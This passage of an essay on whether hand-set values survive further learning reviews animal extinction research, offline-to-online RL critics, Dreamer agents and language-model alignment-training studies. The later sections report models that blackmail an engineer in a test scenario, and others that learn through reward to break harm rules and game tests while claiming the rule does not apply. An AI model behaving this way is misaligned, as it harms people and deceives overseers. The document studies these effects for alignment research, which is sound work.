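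This suggests that removing the shocks gradually could make extinction last. If seven of the next ten tones bring a shock, the animal could easily put this down to chance, since exactly seven shocks in ten tones would occur about 6% of the time even if the chance of a shock were still 90%. The animal then has to adjust its old expectation to fit the change. Gershman, Jones and colleagues tested the idea on rats in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013). Rats that received shocks less and less often during extinction later showed less return of fear than rats whose shocks stopped at once.

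A hand-set value may not get the same protection. The rat's old association survives because many past experiences support it, and the rat can attribute them to a different cause from its new experiences. The edited machine has no such past, because thoughts of flourishing never brought the reward it now predicts. Its first experiences after the edit might therefore correct the value. Designers could try to give it a suitable past by rewarding thoughts of flourishing for a while and then stopping abruptly. But an old association preserved this way does not guide an animal's behaviour while the animal believes the new cause is at work. The machine would likewise keep the value but act on it only if it inferred that the old conditions had returned.

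### Likings that outlast their cause

Evaluative conditioning changes how much a person likes something by pairing it with something pleasant or unpleasant. Advertisers try this when they show a drink beside smiling people. Psychologists long suspected that likings formed this way resist extinction better than fears do, because people may still like the drink after seeing it many times without the smiling people.

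The largest body of evidence supports a weaker version of that claim. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues combined 214 studies in *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans* (2010) and found that the pairings had an average effect on liking of about half a standard deviation. The effect was smaller after an extinction phase than straight after the pairings. So encountering something without the pleasant stimulus it was paired with weakens the liking, though often without removing it.

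A like or dislike might last because it doesn't depend on expecting anything. Someone can dislike a song that was playing during a painful breakup without expecting anything bad to happen when it plays again. Without that expectation, there is no prediction error when nothing bad happens. Byrnes's valence works differently, since later signals from the hardwired part correct it. If some human likes and dislikes aren't subject to that correction, his model of the critic is incomplete, and designers might be able to copy whatever protects them. The evidence so far is too thin to show this, because most of these experiments concern mild preferences, and participants who remember the pairings may simply report ratings that fit them.

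A change in preference can also last for months even when the item was never paired with anything pleasant. In cue-approach training, people respond quickly to a neutral cue that accompanies certain items, and afterwards they tend to prefer those items. Botvinik-Nezer, Salomon and Schonberg (2019), in *Enhanced Bottom-Up and Reduced Top-Down fMRI Activity*, scanned 36 people before the training, straight after and 30 days later. The immediate change in preference was associated with activity in perceptual regions, and the long-term change with reduced activity in parietal regions that exert top-down control.

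The training may change what people notice more than what they expect to enjoy. In Byrnes's model, a concept counts for more in a thought when it gets more attention, so a lasting shift in attention could look like a lasting change in value. Reward also does little to reverse a small preference between similar items, because someone who picks one good snack over another is not disappointed. By contrast, a value of 100 that no reward supports would produce a large error every time.

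### What upbringing leaves behind

Laboratory studies follow a value for days or months, whereas Byrnes's *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* considers change over decades. It contrasts two accounts of how people acquire habits and preferences. In the "learn-then-get-stuck" account, children learn patterns of thought and behaviour and keep them for life. In the "continuous learning" account, which Byrnes favours, people keep adjusting to whatever their innate reward function rewards in their current surroundings. A child learns what feels good around parents, then around friends, and later as an adult.

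If Byrnes is right, values that parents instil should fade after the child leaves home, except where the child's own innate rewards support them. His main evidence is research on heritability. In *Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together* (1988), Tellegen, Lykken and colleagues compared 331 pairs of twins raised together with 71 pairs raised apart. They attributed between 39% and 58% of the variation in each personality trait to genes. Growing up in the same family had a negligible effect on all but two of the 14 traits they measured. Adoption studies have found similar results. In *Personality Resemblance in Adoptive Families* (1987), Loehlin, Willerman and Horn followed up adoptive families after ten years and found that the adopted children did not resemble their adoptive families in personality, but modestly resembled birth mothers they had never known.

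These results could mean either that a value faded or that it never formed. Byrnes gives reasons to expect weak effects from the start. Parents cannot see a child's thoughts, so they may praise a child who has misbehaved without getting caught, and the child may not even enjoy the praise. A child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding might also have 3,000 of them a day but receive parental praise only a few times.

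Religion provides a better test, because many parents deliberately teach it and children often adopt it. In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religiousness* (2005), Koenig, McGue and colleagues asked 273 pairs of adult male twins how religious they were now and had been when growing up. The family environment accounted for 56% of the variation in adolescence but only 18% in adulthood, while the share due to genes rose from 12% to 44%. The twins were about 33 years old on average and had to remember their adolescence, so the 56% figure may be unreliable. Still, the drop is roughly what we would expect if early values weaken after parents stop rewarding them, and the remaining family influence is evidence that they need not vanish.

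Byrnes adds that whole cultures change their views. Most Americans once opposed gay marriage, and he says that almost nobody does now. The shift was large, but he overstates it. Such changes are weaker evidence about how reward affects values, because younger generations replace older ones, and people may change their opinion of a policy after learning new facts without changing their basic values.

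A commenter on Byrnes's essay accepted that people rarely get stuck permanently, but argued that there are so many ways to live that someone who starts out in one direction may not reach the alternatives within a lifetime. In a later discussion, another participant said that a person who learned an instrument as a child continues to enjoy playing, while an adult beginner faces years of effort before it becomes enjoyable. Byrnes agreed that people can miss out on things they would love because they never try them, but he regarded this as the exception.

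The musician's love of playing lasts because early practice made playing rewarding. A hand-set value could last in a similar way. Suppose a machine that valued flourishing became good at helping people. If grateful people kept it charged and repaired, its unchanged innate rewards would begin to support the value. The amount of support would depend on the machine's surroundings, and the support would end if the machine found an easier way to get the same rewards.

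### Phobias and accents

Byrnes acknowledges two cases in which people seem to get stuck. Childhood phobias sometimes last into adulthood, and regional accents usually do. He explains the two differently, and the difference matters for gating.

A phobia can last because the fear itself makes each encounter unpleasant, which keeps the learned value of the feared thing low. Byrnes calls this kind of self-confirming prediction "defer-to-predictor mode". In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he connects it to an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on "trapped priors", beliefs so strong that they shape the experiences that ought to correct them. If just thinking of a spider causes intense arousal, nothing in the brain registers that the reaction to a garden spider was unwarranted. A thousand harmless encounters may then teach the person nothing, although carefully designed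 exposure therapy can help.

So reward still supports a lasting phobia, because the reward signal has changed while the ordinary learning of value continues. Avoidance also helps the phobia last, since someone who stays away from spiders has few encounters to learn from. Designers who want to copy this persistence would have to build a reaction to flourishing that feeds into the machine's reward, as the thought assessor does.

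Accents are a better example of gating. Byrnes thinks they persist because the learning rate in part of the cortex falls towards zero after childhood. But an accent is a skill, and he believes that the prefrontal cortex, which matters more for goals, keeps a high learning rate throughout life. He is also sure that people keep learning desires from reward. If something you loved as a child turned out to be miserable and embarrassing two days in a row, he says, you would probably not try it a third time. If he is right, accents show that the brain can freeze a skill, but we have no example of it freezing a desire.

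### A reward signal that the brain cannot predict away

Addiction looks like the opposite of fading, because people may continue to want a drug long after it has stopped being enjoyable. David Redish proposed an explanation in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). Normally, the prediction error shrinks as a reward becomes expected, and learning stops. Drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine directly, and dopamine is widely thought to carry the prediction error. Redish therefore assumed that the error after taking a drug could never fall below a certain positive amount. In simplified form, his rule is

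error = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

where D is the drug's direct effect on dopamine. With a learning rate of 0.1 and D = 10, each dose adds at least 1 to the value of taking the drug, however high that value already is. An ordinary reward of 10 would raise a value to 10 and no further. After 500 doses, the drug's value would have risen by at least 500.

Redish's model predicts that blocking should fail with cocaine, which researchers can test in animals. In blocking, a rat that has learned that a tone means food learns little about a light that later appears with the tone, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no error to learn from. If cocaine always produces a positive error, an added light should gain value even when the tone already predicts cocaine.

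Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in rats in *Blocking of Conditioning to a Cocaine-Paired Stimulus* (2007) and found blocking. A stimulus presented with an established cue for cocaine gained less value than it did in rats without the earlier training. The rats apparently predicted cocaine well enough to stop learning from it. This counts against the strongest form of Redish's model, though prediction may still fail to cancel part of the drug signal, and other drugs may behave differently.

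Even if Redish were right, addiction would not show that unsupported values last. In the model, the value rises because each dose sends a powerful teaching signal. When the drug does not arrive, D is 0 and the ordinary error lowers the value again. A programmer could still use the formula in a machine, applying it whenever flourishing is active. A positive D would make the value grow without limit, along with the value of anything that regularly came before it. Setting D to 0 would be safer, but errors could then raise the value and never lower it, so lucky results in a noisy world would still bias it upward.

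### How far animals can stand in for a machine

Every animal in these experiments still had its innate rewards, which limits what we can infer about a machine from its behaviour. The mice that hurried to the place they had learned during sleep to value were also curious, cautious and prone to boredom. They may have left to explore elsewhere, even though the place's value had barely changed. In a machine with few competing drives, the same decline in value could affect behaviour less.

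Human values that last a lifetime are just as hard to interpret. If Byrnes's account of compassion is right, a person who cares about others at 20 and still does at 80 has had 60 years of innate social reward. A machine rewarded only for a growing bank balance would have no equivalent, so lasting kindness in people doesn't show that a hand-set value would last in the machine. Heritability research suggests instead that instilled values fade, but it is also hard to apply to machines. Adults may drift back towards typical human preferences because they share human drives, and a machine with different drives would drift towards something else.

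The artificial values were also weak compared with the one in Byrnes's plan. Shibata and colleagues made neutral faces slightly more or less likeable, which gave participants no reason to change how they lived or to defend the new preference. In Byrnes's plan, designers would make flourishing the machine's strongest value. Such a value would cause larger errors and might fade faster, but a machine that understood this danger would also have a strong motive to protect the value.

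There is no reason to expect that animals evolved the simple update rule used in most of the calculations. An animal that forgot every danger after a few safe days might not live long, which could be why old fears return so easily. A machine's programmer decides whether it has any similar protection. Existing methods would allow a more direct test of whether learned values fade in animals. Researchers could use Redondo and colleagues' technique to make a neutral memory pleasant, activate it daily for several months without any reward, and then test the mouse both in its usual box and in an unfamiliar one.

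## Do values set in advance survive further training in artificial agents?

Artificial agents are easier to study than mice because researchers can read an agent's values at any point in its training. The nearest match to a hand-set value is a critic that an agent learns from old recordings and then corrects with new rewards during live training. Language models are a looser comparison because most have no separate store of values, so researchers have to infer the lasting effects of earlier training from a model's answers and actions.

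### When a trained critic meets live rewards

Practice with a real robot is slow and sometimes dangerous, so engineers often train an agent on recordings first (offline) and then let it continue by trial and error (online). The critic in these experiments is usually a Q-function, which estimates the value of each action in each situation. The recordings cover only some actions, and the critic can badly overestimate the others. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common offline method, counters this by lowering the estimated values of actions missing from the recordings.

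Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues found in *Cal-QL* (2023) that this caution can cause trouble later. CQL's values were often far below the rewards the agent could actually get. When live training began, some agents got worse and then needed a lot of practice to return to their starting level.

For example, suppose grasping a pen is worth 80 and swatting it is worth 40, but the critic's estimates are 10 and 5. The order is right, so the agent prefers grasping. If it then happens to swat the pen once, a learning rate of 0.2 raises the estimate for swatting from 5 to 12, above the 10 for grasping, and the agent switches to the worse action. It switches back only after it has tried grasping and corrected that estimate too.

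Nakamoto and colleagues saw this pattern in a robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. The critic's average value jumped when live training started, and performance recovered as the values reached their true range. The worst result came from a robot hand with 28 degrees of freedom that had to turn a pen. Its score with CQL fell from 55 out of 100 before live training to 13 afterwards. That drop was unusual, since CQL improved on nine of the 11 tasks and its average score rose from 42 to 71.

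The remedy changes one line of code. Training stops pushing a value down once the value falls below what the recorded behaviour earned. If that was 50 in the pen example, both actions start at roughly 50 or more, and trying a swat worth 40 lowers its value instead of raising it. With this change, the pen score rose from 79 to 99, and the average over all tasks rose from 44 to 90. The change mattered most when the recordings were narrow. In a maze where every recording ran from the same start to the same goal, CQL's values were much too low and the agent never recovered from its drop in performance. With varied recordings, CQL's values already had about the right scale.

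CQL's values were too low, whereas the hand-set value in Byrnes's plan is probably too high. An agent learns that a value is too high by acting on it, so it would find this error without departing from its usual behaviour. But the pen task shows that an agent can lose a sensible preference only because the numbers are on the wrong scale. Designers who set the value of flourishing at 100 would need to know how large the machine's other values are. If flourishing actually brought rewards worth 300 and a rival activity had a learned value of 200, the machine would pursue the rival, and might take a long time to learn that flourishing brought more reward.

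More recent experiments suggest that a pretrained Q-function is often not worth keeping. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026), Dong, Polonsky and colleagues compared pairs of agents on six robot-arm tasks, from lifting a block to solving a puzzle with lights. Both agents in a pair began with the same trained policy, but one had a pretrained Q-function and the other a random one. Pretraining the Q-function helped little or not at all, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Any early advantage disappeared as training went on. This fits Wiewiora's theorem about starting values, although the theorem covers only table-based learners. The two Q-functions may still have ended up with different values despite equal success rates, but whatever remained of the pretrained values no longer affected performance.

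Dong and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained critic, which learns how good each action is if the agent keeps behaving as it did before. Live training improves the agent's behaviour, so the correct values change. The mismatch remained even when they started from a policy that succeeded almost every time, and three ways of adjusting the critic in advance failed to remove it. A value can therefore be accurate when live training starts and become inaccurate later, even though the reward function stays the same. Similarly, as a machine became better at helping people, the correct value of each step would change.

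Their remedy is to train several policies on the same recordings, let each of them act, and begin live training with the pooled experience. Performance was on average 1.26 times as high as with an ordinary pretrained critic. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) discards the old critic, on the grounds that long training on recordings gives it a systematic bias. A new critic first trains briefly on the recordings, so that it doesn't ruin the policy with random value estimates. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the old value function and adds a second one, prepared specifically for the live phase.

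A critic can also deteriorate without any contrary reward. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) examines agents that no longer have their old recordings but continue with behaviour cloning, which trains an agent to imitate stored actions. Cloning narrowed the range of things these agents did. Their critics then had too little variety to learn from, and the critics' internal representations became too crude to properly separate good situations from bad ones. Switching off the cloning prevented this. Designers who try to protect a value by keeping an agent's behaviour close to what it did in the past might do similar damage.

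These engineers all treat the live reward as correct and want the critic to fit it quickly. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the choice as a balance between stability and plasticity, but its aim is still a higher reward. The experiments therefore support the prediction that continued reward overrides earlier values, but they provide much less evidence about how long a value could last if designers tried to preserve it against the reward.

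### Critics that learn from imagined experience

A brain-like machine would also have a world model, which could speed up the loss of a value set by hand. Dreamer, a family of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, illustrates how this could happen. A Dreamer agent trains a world model, including a reward predictor, on its recorded experience. It then simulates short sequences of events that start from recorded situations, and trains its critic mainly on the rewards predicted along the way.

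The effect on a hand-set value in such an agent is derived here, not observed in an experiment. Suppose designers raise the value of situations in which people flourish to 100 without changing the reward predictor, which has learned to predict no reward in these situations. Each imagined visit then produces the same error as a real visit would, starting at −100, and lowers the value just as much. At a learning rate of 0.001, an agent that imagined 10,000 visits a day would lose nine tenths of the value in under six hours, even while disconnected from the world. The earlier calculation, for a hundred real visits a day, gave three weeks.

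Designers could edit the reward predictor as well, so that imagined flourishing brings a reward of 100. The error is then zero and the value holds, but only for as long as the prediction does. The agent goes on training the predictor on its recordings, in which flourishing brought nothing. Suppose that in each round the critic learns from one imagined visit and the predictor then learns from one recorded visit, both with a learning rate of 0.1. If nothing of value follows the visit, then after n rounds

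predicted reward = 100 × 0.9ⁿ

value = 0.9ⁿ × (100 + 11.1n)

After ten rounds the value is about 74, compared with 35 if the designers had edited only the critic. It falls below 10 after 38 rounds instead of 22. The second edit delays the loss but does not prevent it, and the agent can still undo both edits without new experience.

Designers might next rewrite the recordings, replacing each reward of 0 for flourishing with 100. But new experience would keep adding visits with a reward of 0. Once these make up a tenth of the recorded visits, the prediction falls to 90, and it keeps falling as new recordings replace old ones. To stop this, designers would have to rewrite every new recording too, which would in effect give the agent a concept-based reward. They could also freeze the predictor's output for flourishing, but that works like a frozen thought assessor and has the same weakness.

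Setting a concept's value by hand would be harder in Dreamer than in the calculations. Dreamer's critic is a neural network that takes a long list of numbers describing the situation as input, with no separate entry for each concept. Raising the value of one concept would probably change the values of others that the network represents similarly.

Neither Nakamoto and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues edited the value of a single concept in an agent with a world model and then tracked that value as the agent kept learning from reward. Dreamer would suit such an experiment. Researchers could choose a game object that never brings reward, raise its value, and compare three agents: one with only an edited critic, one with an edited critic and reward predictor, and one with both of those edits and rewritten recordings. The derivation predicts that the first agent would lose the raised value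 first, the second next, and the third last.

### Language models under training that does not oppose the value

A language model first learns to predict text, then imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then learns from preferences between answers or from rewards. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that models expressed on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, during the last two stages. They asked four models 550 questions at intervals and used another model, GPT-4o, to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

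Supervised fine-tuning set the stances quickly. When a small Llama model learned from real conversations between people and a chatbot, its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly early in training. Further training on two widely used preference datasets changed the stances much less, though the probability of a supportive answer on climate change still rose by 0.20 with one training method and by 0.27 with another. Bhatia and colleagues call the later changes minimal, which slightly understates them.

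The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differed mostly in style and very little in stance, so training on them gave little signal to change the models' stances. To test this explanation, the researchers wrote a new dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing answer. Even then, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, barely changed the small Llama model's stances. Its support on immigration changed by 0.00 when training favoured support and by −0.02 when training favoured opposition. PPO uses the same reference-model penalty as RLHF, and the stances moved further when the researchers weakened that penalty. Direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model, raised support by 0.53 when training agreed with the model's existing leaning. When training opposed that leaning, the model moved only part of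 the way towards the stance being trained.

The stances lasted in one case because the later data had little bearing on them, and in the other because a penalty kept the model's answers from changing much. Neither would do much to preserve a hand-set value in a brain-like machine that receives contrary rewards and is free to act in new ways.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of lasting improvement. The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave well. In a fictional scenario that tempts a model to blackmail an engineer, this training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. That drop was measured before any further reinforcement learning.

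To see whether such gains last, Kutasov and colleagues continued training several versions of a smaller model, rewarding harmless behaviour. The versions that had learned from the documents kept their lead throughout. But these rewards supported the character described in the documents, much as a matching reward supports a hand-set value. The researchers do not claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

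OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested what happens when later rewards neither reinforce nor counteract the earlier training. It used documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had reported that models first trained on examples of well-behaved AIs still did better on misalignment tests after later training. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, a second on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

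On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were small. In conversations and in tasks where the models acted on their own, the first two showed no consistent difference. On one benchmark, the model that had learned from bad examples behaved better. OpenAI concludes that the effects tend to disappear during the later training. Some of them may never have spread beyond situations like those in the documents, in which case the later training doesn't explain their absence elsewhere.

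### Language models under training that rewards the opposite

The largest measured loss comes from an experiment that put two motives in conflict. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models act as dispatchers who assign trading crews to jobs. A dispatcher can follow a charter, which among other things favours qualified crews that have had little work that year, or hire the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about dispatchers who follow the charter, then showed it 8,192 example decisions.

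A model that had first learned to follow the charter was trained on examples in which the charter and the price always favoured the same crew. It learned the task, and in later tests where the two conflicted, it still followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by decisions in which the dispatcher ignored the charter to save money. After this training, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. A model that had first learned to save money was somewhat more stable. Its rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46% when 2% of the examples favoured the charter.

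In conversation, this model described and endorsed the charter's rules about as often as the model that still followed them. With the conflicting examples, however, it followed the rules less and less as the charter's crew became more expensive, whereas before the price had hardly mattered. Designers who only asked it about its values would have missed the change, just as they would miss the cancellation of a frozen value if they inspected only that value. The outcomes are similar, but the experiment does not show that they have the same cause.

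These conflicting examples were demonstrations to imitate, not rewards. Baines and colleagues also replaced the example decisions with reinforcement learning in a different model. The charter documents had raised charter-following by 34% after supervised training, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. Both motives again led to the same choice in the training cases, so an installed motive can lose influence even when no reward directly opposes it.

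Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used rewards that did oppose the earlier training. They taught an open OpenAI model a constitution of five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game a test, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for breaking either the rule about harm or the rule about gaming tests, and it learned to do so. The earlier training delayed the model in learning to break the rule about harm, but by the end it broke that rule about as often as a model that had never learned the constitution. The delay was about as long when the researchers left the rule about harm out of the constitution, so the rule itself cannot explain the delay. When the model broke this rule, it usually wrote in its reasoning that the rule did not apply.

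The values survived better outside the behaviour that earned the reward. The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted. After learning to cheat on coding tasks, the models still cheated on a set of short written tasks about half as often as a model without the constitution. But the preference for America often eroded, even when further training did not reward the opposite preference. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that values lasted in some earlier studies because the later training did not reward the opposite behaviour.

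A second OpenAI experiment shows a similar difference between the behaviour that later training targets and everything else. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution in realistic conversations. They then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice, and did the same to a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Each test gives a score between 0 and 1:

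| Test | Drop without the earlier training | Drop with it |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behaviour | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's written rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The earlier training hardly protected the model's score on the main medical test, but it did a lot to stop the damage from spreading. The cause is uncertain because the comparison model had had no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that a large amount of reinforcement learning for any aim might have the same effect.

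This is only mildly encouraging for a hand-set value. A language model can stay honest in conversation while it learns to cheat at coding, because the two situations differ. But a machine that acted every day on the value it placed on flourishing would receive rewards that didn't support that value in the same situations where it most needed it.

### Edited facts and shared weights

Knowledge editing comes closer to setting a value by hand. Researchers directly change a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question, without retraining it on a large set of examples. This places a single chosen item in a network that then continues to learn, although the item is a fact rather than a value and the model receives no reward for it.

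*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that when several edited models were fine-tuned on commonsense reasoning data unrelated to the edits, most lost some of the new facts. In the worst case, researchers had used a method called AlphaEdit to put 1,000 facts into Llama 2. The model gave the edited answer 93.23% of the time before fine-tuning and 50.45% afterwards. In a few cases the edits lasted, and in one the success rate rose by 3.37 percentage points because some edits that had failed at first began to work.

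*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that whether an edit survives depends on the editing method and on the kind of training that follows. The edits included false claims, such as that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5. The researchers removed anything related to an edit from the later training data, so nothing in it contradicted the edited facts. Facts added with AlphaEdit were easier to remove than those added with an older method, MEMIT. AlphaEdit stores facts in a part of the weight space that the model's existing knowledge doesn't use, and later training can overwrite that part without penalty.

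In a neural network, many concepts share the same weights, so a machine could lose part of the value it places on flourishing while learning about something else. The table-based calculations leave out this kind of loss because they give each concept its own number. Designers could reduce the risk by storing the value outside the shared weights, as long as the rest of the machine still responded to it.
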